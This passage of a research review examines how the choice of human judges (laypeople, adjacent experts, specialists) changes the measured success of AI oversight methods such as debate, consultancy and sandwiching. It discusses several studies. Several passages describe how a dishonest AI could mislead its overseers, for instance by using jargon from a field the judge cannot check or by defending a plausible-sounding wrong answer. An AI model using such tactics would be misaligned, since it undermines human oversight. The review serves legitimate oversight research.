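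When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points in each group, which could be chance. Physicians replaced a correct leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. Committing to an answer first may have protected them, but they also had few correct answers to lose. The accuracy of a group that is right 13% of the time can't fall by more than 13 points. If the physicians did about as well alone on these photographs as on the rest, a 1.2-point fall would be 9% of the primary-care physicians' correct answers and 4% of the dermatologists'.

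The generalists did follow the advice more often. On photographs where two versions of the AI system gave the same suggestion, generalists using the weaker version changed their list in 54% of cases, and dermatologists using it did so in 40%. The researchers had made the stronger version by correcting most of the weaker one's mistakes, which raised its accuracy to 84%. They didn't tell the physicians how accurate either version was, but showed them the correct answer after each photograph. Both groups changed their list 7 percentage points more often with the stronger version, so the generalists seem to have adjusted to its track record as well as the dermatologists did.

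Knowledge of the subject still affected how useful the advice was. The weaker version was about equally accurate on light and dark skin, yet it widened the gap between primary-care physicians' accuracy on light skin and on dark skin by five points. The researchers found no such effect for dermatologists, and suggest that generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin and so have less knowledge to check a suggestion against.

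The layout of the screen mattered about as much as the AI system. When the button for making the AI's suggestion the leading diagnosis came last instead of first, accuracy with AI assistance was 12 points lower for dermatologists and 7 points lower for primary-care physicians. Two studies with different screens could therefore get different results for how well a group uses advice, even with identical participants.

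### When the best readers lose the most

More skill doesn't always protect people from bad advice. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, a review of AI in radiology, describes Povyakalo and colleagues' reanalysis of an experiment in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. This older kind of software marks possibly cancerous areas. Povyakalo and colleagues grouped the readers by measured skill, not by training.

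With the software, the 44 less skilled readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six most skilled readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult ones (95% confidence interval 3 to 26 points). The software had mostly detected the easier cancers. A likely explanation is that skilled readers can find cancers the software misses, but become less suspicious when they see no mark. Less skilled readers would have missed many of those cancers anyway.

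Six people are too few to settle the matter, but the mechanism is plausible. It contradicts an assumption of the simple model with k and q, that the AI system never persuades judges to abandon what they know. Judges who know more have more correct answers to abandon, so wrong advice could reduce adjacent experts' accuracy more than laypeople's on questions the experts could have answered from their own knowledge.

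### Other differences between the groups

Physicians in different specialties differ in more than their distance from the subject. In the 2021 X-ray experiment, the radiologists averaged about seven years of experience, the emergency physicians six and the internal medicine physicians four. Radiologists also look at images all day and probably feel more entitled to reject a diagnosis. Comparing them with emergency physicians therefore can't separate the effect of subject knowledge from that of practice or confidence.

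These adjacent experts are also unusually close to the subject. Emergency physicians read X-rays as part of their job, whereas the specialists who attempted GPQA questions outside their own field did little better than chance.

The choice of cases can matter more than the choice of people. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) used questions chosen because fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered them correctly. When a language model gave an answer without explanation or sources, participants agreed with 67% of its right answers and 78% of its wrong ones. On questions like these, a pool of participants could appear much better at resisting an AI system simply because they don't share a common misconception.

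How well a group resists wrong advice also depends on which decision the researchers score. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested residents, physicians still in specialist training, on breast images. When the AI estimate was wrong, 19.4% of the residents' correct BI-RADS ratings came with a treatment decision that followed the wrong estimate. Scoring only the ratings would have missed these cases.

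None of the wrong advice in the group comparisons came from a system trying to win an argument. A physician who doubted a suggested diagnosis could reject it without hearing a reply, whereas a consultant or debater can answer the objection. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used human and AI advisers who could be instructed to argue for an incorrect answer, and asked participants how much they had studied physics, logic, probability, ethics and public policy. Comparing how people with and without training in a question's subject respond to such advisers would be closer to an oversight experiment than any of the medical comparisons.

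Every group in those comparisons also consisted of physicians. Such designs may hide difficulties that members of the public have, because the researchers give everyone finished advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios, some with a language model and others with any source they liked. The models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the people who chose their own sources. The researchers attribute this gap to how people and models interacted, so a layperson may fail as an overseer before there is any advice to judge.

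Laypeople may do better when they are simply shown the advice. In *But it sounded confident*, 115 users rated chatbot answers to everyday medical questions. For chest pain, 79% and 87% agreed that two accurate answers were accurate, while 27% agreed that an inaccurate answer was accurate. Asking physicians from several specialties to rate the same answers would show how much medical training improves these judgments.

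## How well educated people judge claims outside their own field

The medical comparisons leave out most of the people an oversight study might recruit, such as a physicist judging a claim in psychology or a historian judging one in medicine. Psychologists, economists and education researchers have studied such people, though without AI. They asked experts, partly trained people and laypeople to judge the same explanations, abstracts or websites, or to predict the same results.

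### Irrelevant neuroscience

Technical detail can make an argument more convincing even when it adds nothing. Weisberg and colleagues showed this in 2008 with three experiments on what they called the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues describe the original study and repeat it in modified form in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (2024).

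Participants read explanations of findings from psychology, such as the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation gave a cause, in this case that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view. A bad one only restated the finding, for example by saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Each explanation also came in a version that mentioned brain scans and frontal lobe circuits without explaining anything more.

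Weisberg and colleagues tested 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and the students, but not to the experts, who rated good explanations lower when they contained it. Taking the class therefore did not protect the students from this effect, though 22 people is a small group.

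None of these groups consisted of people with scientific training in another field. Väth and colleagues included some people with such training in an online study of 430 people at six levels of education, who rated up to four explanations each on a scale from −3 to 3. The more training people had, the less the irrelevant neuroscience raised their ratings. The table shows the study's regression coefficients converted to odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means adding the neuroscience doubled the odds of a higher rating, and a ratio of 1 means it made no difference.

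| Level of education | People | Odds ratio for adding irrelevant neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| No high-school diploma | 37 | 2.7 |
| High-school diploma | 124 | 2.0 |
| General university degree | 112 | 1.5 |
| Degree in natural sciences | 73 | 1.1 |
| Doctorate in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | 0.8 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in those fields | 51 | 0.6 |

Giving a good explanation instead of a bad one also had an odds ratio of 2.0, so for people with only a high-school diploma, mentioning the brain helped an explanation about as much as making it a good one.

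The natural scientists come closest to adjacent experts, and the neuroscience hardly affected them. But the regression treats the six levels as equally spaced, so their estimate of 1.1 depends partly on the responses of the groups above and below them. Their category also required only a degree and may include biologists who had studied some neuroscience.

More training did not detectably help people tell good explanations from bad ones, but this result is tentative because the researchers had planned for 1,000 participants and had to stop early. Good explanations received an average rating of 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, and even some neuroscientists gave bad explanations a 2 or a 3. Väth and colleagues also cite a 2019 study in which experts rated good explanations 2.19 points higher than bad ones, and earlier work in which people who had taken science courses were better at telling them apart.

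The basic effect on laypeople has held up well. A meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, cited by Väth and colleagues, found a mild effect that was very unlikely to be due to chance. Longer explanations also get higher ratings, but *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) found that length and neuroscience raised ratings independently. A related claim, that pictures of brains make a text more credible, has held up less well. After failing to build on that finding, Michael, Newman and colleagues ran ten replication experiments with nearly 2,000 people, reported in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (2013).

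Results can also depend heavily on which explanation people read. At the University of Göttingen, 887 biology and biochemistry undergraduates each rated one version of the curse-of-knowledge explanation on a scale from −2 to 2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while the bad one averaged near zero in both cases. The students seem to have resisted the jargon, but graduates in the online study responded similarly to this item, so the item may be unusual. The pattern also took about 400 ratings to stabilize. If every judge in an oversight study answered the same few questions, researchers could easily mistake a peculiarity of those questions for a difference between pools of judges.

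### A meaningless equation

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) compared people trained in different fields. He recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online work platform. All reported having a postgraduate degree, usually a master's, and experience of reading research. They read the abstracts of two published pieces of research and rated the quality of each piece from 0 to 100. One abstract was about food-sharing among the Meriam people of Australia's Torres Strait, and the other was about how a criminal record affects job seekers.

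Eriksson added a sentence containing an equation to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. The equation came from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and its symbols matched nothing in either abstract. The table shows how much higher people rated the abstract that included the equation, with confidence intervals calculated from the reported standard deviations.

| Field of degree | People | Advantage of the abstract with the equation | 95% confidence interval |
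|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 points | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 points | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 points | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 points | 5.4 to 22.4 |

Eriksson counts medicine among the fields that showed no effect, but that group had only 16 people, so the effect could be zero, or it could be larger than the one for the humanities and social sciences.

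Both abstracts came from the social sciences, so the graduates in mathematics and science were generally further from the subject than the social scientists. They were still less impressed by the equation. Their knowledge of mathematics probably protected them, although Eriksson didn't test this directly. Research experience didn't seem to help, since the effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

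The neuroscientists in the other experiments also were not fooled by jargon from a field they knew. An adjacent expert may therefore resist technical language from her own field but be as impressed as anyone else by technical language from another. A chemist judging a biology question would probably notice an impossible reaction, but might accept a nonsensical statistical method.

The effect was modest, about a third of a standard deviation for the humanities and social science graduates. All participants reported having a postgraduate degree, so we can't tell from the experiment whether these graduates did better or worse than laypeople. Some may not have had the degree, because the advertisement asked for one and Eriksson relied on self-reports.

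### How fact-checkers read websites

Judges who can search the web can check a claim instead of relying on how it sounds. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 historians with doctorates, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites and look up social and political issues. Historians spend their careers weighing sources, so they are a good test of whether research skill carries over to unfamiliar material.

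Many of the historians did poorly. Like the students, they tended to stay on a website and judge it by what they found there, and they often trusted an official-looking logo or domain name. The fact-checkers scanned the site, left it, and opened new tabs to look up the organisation behind it in other sources. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. The fact-checkers reached better-supported conclusions in much less time.

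The historians' training may even have misled them. In a task described in MiddleWeb's *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do*, many of them judged medical organisations' websites by features such as fonts and footnotes, and several chose the wrong organisation as the more reputable. Footnotes are some evidence of credibility in scholarly publishing, where several safeguards keep citations reliable, but anyone can add them to a website.

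Fact-checkers spent longer than the other groups looking through a page of search results before they clicked on anything, according to Digital Promise, an education non-profit. Some historians and students also left the original site to check it, but didn't search well. For example, Stanford News (2017) reports that they didn't put quotation marks around an exact phrase.

With ten people in each professional group, only large differences are reliable. If all ten fact-checkers got a task right, at least five of the ten historians would have to get it wrong for the difference to be statistically significant. Fact-checkers also check websites for a living, so on this task they were the experts and the historians were the adjacent experts. The study suggests that a doctorate is a poor substitute for practice in the kind of checking a task requires, but it doesn't show that degrees are useless.

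It might help if researchers told judges to ask whether a source is worth reading before they read it. The freelancers in *Confirmation bias*, whose research made them more confident in wrong answers, might have done better if they had done this. The instruction would be easy to give, but Wineburg and McGrew observed people who already had the habit, so their study doesn't show how quickly others could acquire it.

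### Predicting the results of experiments

Experts may be more accurate than non-experts by one measure but not by another. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academic experts to forecast how people would perform a simple task under 15 conditions, including various payments and other forms of motivation. Doctoral students, undergraduates, business students and an online sample made the same forecasts.

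The experts as a group were more accurate than the non-experts when accuracy meant coming close to the actual results. They were no better at putting the 15 conditions in the right order. An invented example with three conditions shows how this can happen:

| | Actual output | Expert's forecast | Layperson's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 1,500 | 1,550 | 1,000 |
| Low payment | 1,900 | 1,980 | 1,400 |
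| High payment | 2,000 | 1,950 | 1,500 |
| Average error | | 60 | 500 |
| Order | | Two conditions reversed | Correct |

Laypeople know that people work harder for more money but have no idea how much people produce, while experts know the rough amount but get a close comparison wrong.

A judge who picks one of two answers only has to rank them, so the ranking measure, on which experts had no advantage, is more relevant to debate. If judges instead have to give a number, such as the probability that an answer is right or the size of an effect, familiarity with typical values could give experts an advantage. Two studies could then reach different conclusions about which pool is better just because their judges gave different kinds of answer.

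Among the academics, accuracy did not correlate with field, academic rank, citations or experience of the setting. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock similarly found that experts making political forecasts outside their specialty did about as well as the specialists. For predictions like these, an expert from a neighbouring field may be able to contribute nearly as much as a specialist.

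The experts' average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts, so much of their error must have varied from person to person. This is encouraging for panels of judges, although no debater was trying to push these forecasters all in the same direction.

DellaVigna and Pope also looked for good forecasters among the non-experts. Effort, confidence and demonstrated ability all predicted accuracy to some extent, more so for non-experts than for experts. DellaVigna and Pope used these measures to select a group of non-experts, who then outperformed the experts on forecasts that had played no part in the selection. This separate test makes the result stronger evidence than the perfect records of the two judges in the 2023 debates, who stood out only because of their scores. The result supports Irving and Askell's proposal to select people for how well they judge, at least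 for judgements that don't depend on anyone's arguments.

Laypeople can also do better than chance at predicting which published findings will replicate. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, showed 27 prominent findings to 233 people without a doctorate in psychology. Participants were right 59% of the time, or 67% when the researchers also told them how strong the original evidence was. In the model with k and q, the 59% gives a k of 0.18 and the 67% gives a q of about 0.60, so a short summary of the evidence helped people on findings they would otherwise have guessed at.

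The study didn't include experts, so it can't show how far behind them laypeople are. Its laypeople were people "without a doctorate in psychology", which describes economists and biologists with doctorates as well as people who never went to university. They also had an advantage that they might lack elsewhere. The Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research* reports the researchers' conclusion that counterintuitive findings are the least likely to replicate. A judge who rejected whatever sounded odd would therefore do quite well on these findings, but badly on physics questions whose correct answers are odd.

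Expertise may also add little in subjects where it's hard to find out who was right. *Uncertainty in experts’ judgments exposes the vulnerability of research reporting anecdotes* found that experts in animal cognition were no better than laypeople at explaining anecdotes about animals' mental abilities. It concludes that nobody is an expert in the strict sense at explaining minds from anecdotes. Specialists in such a subject would be hard to justify as the source of the correct answers in a sandwiching experiment.

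### Overconfidence close to one's own field

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls people who judge matters outside their own field "epistemic trespassers". In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), he argues that they are everywhere in an age of interdisciplinary research, and that recognising this should make people more modest about what they know. Ballantyne and Dunning (2018), in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf*, give the example of Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who championed the health benefits of vitamin C although medical experts denied them.

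Many questions belong to several fields. *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty*, a forum post about Ballantyne's paper, gives the example of moving America's electricity grids to renewable energy, which requires knowledge of engineering, climatology and other fields. An engineer is better qualified to answer than a layperson, but she is still trespassing when she judges the parts outside engineering, and she may not notice where her field ends.

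This suggests an argument against adjacent experts:

1. People judge how much they know about a claim partly by how expert they feel in its subject.
2. Someone with a doctorate in chemistry feels fairly expert in biology, while a layperson does not.
3. The chemist will therefore be too sure of her verdicts on biology questions, and the layperson will know to be careful.

If this is right, adjacent experts could be worse calibrated than laypeople, meaning that their confidence would match their accuracy less closely, even if they were right more often. Suppose an adjacent expert gets 70% of questions right but always claims to be 90% sure, while a layperson gets 60% right and always claims to be 62% sure. The Brier score, a common measure for probability forecasts, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the verdict was right and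 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better.

- **Adjacent expert:** 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25
- **Layperson:** 0.6 × 0.38² + 0.4 × 0.62² = 0.24

The expert is 10 points more accurate but has a slightly worse Brier score. Her score of 0.25 is what anyone would get by answering "50%" every time. Lowering her stated confidence to 70% would improve it to 0.21 without changing her verdicts.

The best evidence for the first step comes from *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2015). The researchers asked people how familiar they were with various terms, some of them invented. People who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to claim knowledge of financial concepts that don't exist, regardless of how much they actually knew. Warning participants that some terms were invented did not weaken this link, so people probably weren't just trying to look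 good. In another experiment, an easy geography quiz made people feel more expert than a hard one did, and led them to claim familiarity with places that don't exist.

The second step is weaker. Atir and colleagues found that people who felt knowledgeable about one subject, such as biology, overclaimed specifically in that subject. So a chemist's confidence in chemistry needn't affect how she judges a question about contract law. The risk is that she will be overconfident in subjects close enough to her own that she feels she knows them. None of these experiments compared laypeople with people who have doctorates in a neighbouring field.

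Later work by the same researchers also separates feeling expert from being expert. *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (2024) proposes that people who really know more about a topic are less likely to claim knowledge of things that don't exist. The people most likely to overclaim would then be those who have learned enough to feel confident but not enough to notice what they are missing. *Learning More Than You Can Know* similarly finds that introductory education leads people to overestimate how much they know. Both an adjacent expert who took one course in the subject years ago and a layperson who has watched a few videos about it may be in this position.

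Laypeople aren't reliably modest either. Ballantyne and Dunning describe a survey in which the people most dismissive of scientists tended to lack basic knowledge of the scientific method. People who understood the method and its limits were more trusting and more willing to defer. A scientist from another field usually has that understanding, so she should be less likely to dismiss a specialist than the third step implies.

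The accuracy results don't settle the question, because most of these experiments did not record how confident people were. DellaVigna and Pope's did, and confidence predicted accuracy better among non-experts than among experts. That fits the argument, but confidence could also be less informative among experts because their accuracy varied less. The experts' forecasts were still closer to the results than the non-experts', so overconfidence alone isn't a good reason to reject a pool of participants.

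Overconfidence does the most harm when a procedure uses confidence to decide things like how much weight to give a vote or when to end a debate. Practice with feedback could help, and Khan and colleagues gave their judges a game for this.

### What carries over to judging an AI system

The researchers in these experiments used the same irrelevant sentence for everyone. An AI system could instead choose technical detail from a field in which the judge would not notice nonsense, such as statistics for a chemist. Scientists would then be less protected than they were against Eriksson's equation.

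However, nobody in those experiments pointed out that the equation was meaningless, as the opposing side could in a debate. Irrelevant detail should therefore do less harm in debate than in consultancy, if the judge believes the objection. The chance to object won't remove the problem, since jargon was among the tricks that changed verdicts in Liu and colleagues' debates, where the other side could reply.

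Lateral reading works for only some of the claims an AI system makes. If the system cites a study or states a rule of contract law, the judge can check independent sources outside the conversation. The system's reputation is of little use, because a consultant that is generally accurate may still have instructions to defend a wrong answer this time. For a new piece of code or a new proof, there may be no independent source to check. The outsiders who attempted GPQA would probably have gained only a little from good search habits.

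Forecasting experiments mostly measure what people believe before they hear an argument. In Hoogeveen and colleagues' study, the 67% figure is closer to a measure of assisted judgement than the 59% figure, but the researchers gave everyone the same honest information about the evidence, whereas a debater would choose which results to mention. Laypeople's sense of what is plausible could also become a weakness. A system that knows more than its supervisors will sometimes be right about something that sounds wrong to them, and a dishonest debater can defend the answer that sounds right.

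Ballantyne's call for modesty is harder to apply to a judge. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley think experts may have good reason to judge matters outside their field more often than most philosophers have recognised, but only if they also know how and to whom to defer. By deference they mean taking other people's opinions very seriously without simply accepting them, which someone overseeing an AI system has to do.

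Researchers could test how much of this applies to oversight by adapting Eriksson's design and adding a meaningless technical sentence to some of an AI system's arguments. Half of these sentences would come from the judge's own field and half from an unfamiliar one. If adjacent experts resisted only the sentences from their own field, their advantage would come from specific knowledge that an AI system could work around. If they resisted both kinds better than laypeople did, that would be evidence of a general skill in judging arguments.

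## How the choice of judges changes an oversight method's measured success

Oversight experiments usually draw their judges from a single pool. Their results, from the first sandwiching trial onward, still give some indication of how much a method's measured success depends on that pool.

### People and a model answering together

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues had each judge answer 100 four-option questions by chatting with a language model, then another 100 alone. The unaided round came second, so any benefit from practice would have made the model's help look less useful. The table leaves out the top scorer on each task, whom the researchers excluded.

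| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, plain prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting technique | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Judge with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four judges with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, a judge and the model together did better than either alone. If the expert estimates are right, chatting with the model closed 55% of the gap on the exam questions and 63% on the timed reading.

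These figures depend on who counted as a judge. The two excluded people, one from each task, scored 84% and 89% without help. If the model's help made no difference to them, including them would reduce the gain from 18 points to about 15 on the exam questions, and from 28 to about 23 on the timed reading, with the same model, method and questions.

### Answering if you know and deferring if you don't

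The judges could have beaten the model by questioning it skilfully, or by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers on the rest. *Confirmation bias* includes a reanalysis of the 2022 data meant to distinguish between these explanations.

On the exam questions, judges were less accurate in longer conversations. They sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. The gap was wider in a second, unpublished dataset that Bowman and colleagues supplied, with 3.6 messages compared with 5.8. Judges were also less likely to be right if they had restarted the conversation, which many did to cross-examine the model. On the timed reading task, conversation length made no detectable difference to accuracy in either dataset.

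The researchers take this as a sign that judges mostly deferred when unsure, but it is weak evidence by itself, because people talk longer about hard questions whatever their strategy. Even a judge who cross-examined the model expertly would send more messages on the questions she found hardest and get more of those wrong. The analysis also treats about 400 answers as independent, although they came from four people.

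A rough calculation supports the researchers' reading, however. On the four-option exam questions, the unaided score of 57.2% corresponds to knowing 43% of the answers and guessing the rest. Suppose the judges answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the other 57%, where it was right as often as it was overall. They would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. They actually scored 75.4%, which they could have reached without any skill at judging the model's answers.

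On the timed reading task, the same calculation gives 72%, but the judges scored 76.8%. The difference of about five points could be luck, because there were only four judges. It could also come from checking the model's claims against the story, which these judges had in front of them. Several asked the model for a quotation and then looked it up, which the judges of exam questions couldn't do because they had no source text.

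The calculation may overestimate how well copying the model would work, since the questions that people don't know are probably harder for the model too. If the model was right on only 50% of those, copying it would have produced a score of about 72%, and the judges would have needed some skill to reach 75.4%. Their notes describe how they learned such skill. They came to trust the model's facts but distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning, and some asked about each answer option separately to look for contradictions.

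Bowman and colleagues had also warned that their result did not justify relying on chat to oversee more capable systems, and that judges sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible. The reanalysis therefore conflicts less with their conclusions than with more optimistic readings of their figures.

### Why the advantage shrinks as models learn more

A judge who answers the questions she knows and defers to the model on the rest can beat the model only on questions that she knows and it gets wrong. If she knows a fraction k of the answers, and the model is right on a fraction m of those, her accuracy exceeds the model's by k × (1 − m). The table shows this advantage for three pools of judges.

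| Share of answers the judge knows (k) | Model right on 57% of them | Model right on 75% | Model right on 90% | Model right on 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 points | 2.5 points | 1 point | 0.3 points |
| 43% | 18 points | 11 points | 4 points | 1 point |
| 80% | 34 points | 20 points | 8 points | 2 points |

None of the three pools judges the model's answers, so they do not differ in how well they judge them. In the first column, a study would report an advantage of 4, 18 or 34 points depending only on whom it recruited. In the last column, the three pools barely differ, and the advantage that looked like successful oversight almost disappears.

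The worry that judges know too much also applies to judges who aren't adjacent experts. Bowman and colleagues did not set out to recruit adjacent experts, but their participants could still have had this advantage on questions that were easy enough for them.

Participants in the first study in *Confirmation bias* knew little about the questions, and they did worse with the model's help than the model did alone. We would expect this if the advantage in 2022 came mostly from the judges' own knowledge. But the model and questions also differed from those in 2022, so the comparison is only suggestive.

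### Uninformed and misinformed judges

Some judges hold false beliefs instead of guessing, and Carro and colleagues built their 2026 experiment around this possibility.

The researchers recruited about 690 English speakers through Prolific and kept 507 judgements after dropping people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. Each participant first chose between two general statements about, for example, whether humans have ever built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of participants with true and false beliefs, and removed some responses at random where one group was too large.

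Each participant then chose between two more specific claims. In the aircraft example, one claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The other was that it supported research into such flights and then abandoned them as unviable. A person who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to prefer the second claim, which is false. After choosing, the participant read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioned a single copy as a consultant, and chose again.

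| Judges | Number | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | +8.5 points |
| Debate, false general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | +24.4 points |
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 points |
| Consultancy, true general belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% | −2.1 points |
| Consultancy, false general belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% | −3.1 points |
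| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | −2.5 points |

The simple model can include misinformed judges if we add b, the fraction of claims about which a judge holds a false belief. If she knows the answers for a fraction k and guesses on the rest, her unaided accuracy is ½ + (k − b) ÷ 2. The judges who started at 20% therefore had false beliefs about at least 60% of the claims.

A gain is easier to achieve when judges start below 50% accuracy, because random guessing would improve their score. If a debate confused all the judges so thoroughly that they guessed at random, the misinformed judges' accuracy would rise from 20% to 50% without their having learned anything. Accuracy among all 92 judges would rise from 41.3% to 50%, which is more than half of the gain that Carro and colleagues measured.

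Confusion can't be the whole explanation, though, because it would have pulled judges with true beliefs down from 62% to 50%, but they rose to 70%. The debates also can't simply have strengthened existing beliefs, since the misinformed judges would then have got worse. Including both kinds of judge makes it possible to rule out these explanations. The changes within each group were not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests, so this argument needs more data.

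### More judges who read the same kind of debate

Carro and colleagues' paper contains more data on the same question. Two other groups did the same task as the 92 judges in the main comparison, reading a debate and giving a verdict, and then discussed it with other judges. The counts in the last row are calculated from the reported percentages.

| What judges did after their verdict | Number | Before debate | After debate | Gain |
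|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 16.3 points |
| Discussed it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 11.0 points |
| Discussed it with two language models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 3.8 points |
| All three groups | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 10.2 points |

The group with the lowest initial accuracy gained the most but did not finish with the highest accuracy. Its low start was probably due in part to bad luck, which would have inflated its gain. The combined gain of about 10 points is a better estimate than that group's 16. It is also much better supported, because 58 judges switched to the right answer and only 25 switched away from it.

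The evidence that debate beat consultancy is weaker. Final accuracy was 58.6% for all the judges who read debates and 48.8% for those who questioned a consultant. The 95% confidence interval for this 10-point difference is wide, from about −2 to 22, mainly because only 80 people took part in the consultancies.

Comparing how much a method improves each pool's accuracy can easily mislead. If laypeople start at 40% accuracy because of a popular misconception, experts from adjacent fields start at 55%, and both groups end at 65%, the method seems to have helped the laypeople by 25 points and the experts by only 10, even though both ended up judging equally well. Comparing each pool's final accuracy under two methods avoids this problem if people are assigned to the methods at random.

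The questions were also unfamiliar. Most people have never considered a claim about mirror life or quantum computers, so the judges' false beliefs may have been little more than hunches. Carro and colleagues wrote the claims themselves and did not have specialists check them.

### Beliefs that people care about

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) concerned COVID-19, which everyone had lived through, so its judges probably had firmer opinions. Debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for judges with mainstream views than for sceptics.

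Carro and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite, since misinformed judges gained 24 points from debate over their own earlier answers and the others gained 9. Compared with consultancy, though, debate raised accuracy by 12 points for judges with true beliefs and 10 points for misinformed judges. The two groups benefited about equally in that comparison, which makes the disagreement between the studies much smaller.

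The remaining difference may come from how strongly people held their beliefs. Someone who has distrusted vaccines for years has arguments ready and may dismiss the debater who contradicts them, while someone with a casual wrong idea about exoplanets has little reason to defend it. But the studies also differed in other ways. Carro and colleagues had each participant judge only one debate, partly to keep one debate from influencing the verdict on another.

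A chemist may hold few false beliefs about biology but hold them firmly, perhaps because they follow from a rule that works well in chemistry, while a layperson may hold more and give them up more easily. Unaided accuracy depends only on how many true and false beliefs people have, so it doesn't measure how hard those beliefs are to change. Asking judges to rate their confidence in their first answer would help.

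### Why panels gained more than their members

After their experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people into 72 panels of three who had read the same debate, but never brought the panels together. When each person's vote was weighted by their confidence, the panels' votes went from 45.8% to 65.3% correct. An ordinary majority vote did nearly as well, rising from 43.1% to 62.5%.

In both cases the panels gained about 19 percentage points, while their members gained only 13 on average. Better judgement after the debate explains only part of the panels' gain, because majority voting also makes a panel less accurate than its members when they are usually wrong. If single judges went from 47% to 60%, panels of three independent judges would go from 45.5% to 64.8%, so part of the panels' larger gain would come from starting lower.

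The final accuracy of 65.3% is therefore more informative than the gain. With 72 panels, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 76%.

The composition of a panel mattered far more than the voting rule. After the debate, the weighted vote was right 86% of the time when most members had started with a true general belief, but only 44% of the time when most had started with a false one. Debate had raised the accuracy of the panels that mostly started with a false belief from 19%, but they still did worse than chance.

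Discussion did not improve the accuracy of voting. Among people who discussed the debate with each other for three to ten minutes, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. Consultancy also raised confidence, from 57 to 73, while accuracy fell slightly. Ranking the methods by judges' confidence alone would have almost reversed their ranking by accuracy.

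### Varying the strength of model judges

Using models as judges lets researchers vary the judge's capability in small steps, which is hard to do with people. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues used four models as judges, ranging from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also supplied the arguments.

Debate clearly beat having the judge answer alone when the debaters could read an article hidden from the judge. Without a hidden article, debate had at most a small advantage. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of those results, debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or just as strong. This suggests that debate works best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters, with something to learn from them but still able to follow their arguments.

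*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, reports that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. On coding and logic tasks where the debaters had no such advantage, debate had no effect.

If people behave in the same way, the choice of judges could determine whether debate appears to work. Adjacent experts who already match the model would gain nothing from debate, and neither would laypeople who couldn't follow the arguments. A researcher who tried only one of these groups might conclude that debate doesn't work, when the result came from the size of the gap between the judges and the model.

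How judges respond to a consultant may also depend on how capable the judges are. Kenton and colleagues found that their model judges believed an open consultant about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In Gaube and colleagues' X-ray experiment, radiologists accepted right advice far more often than wrong advice. The tasks were very different, but researchers who used only weak models as judges might conclude that nobody can tell good advice from bad.

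### How far a weak model can stand in for a layperson

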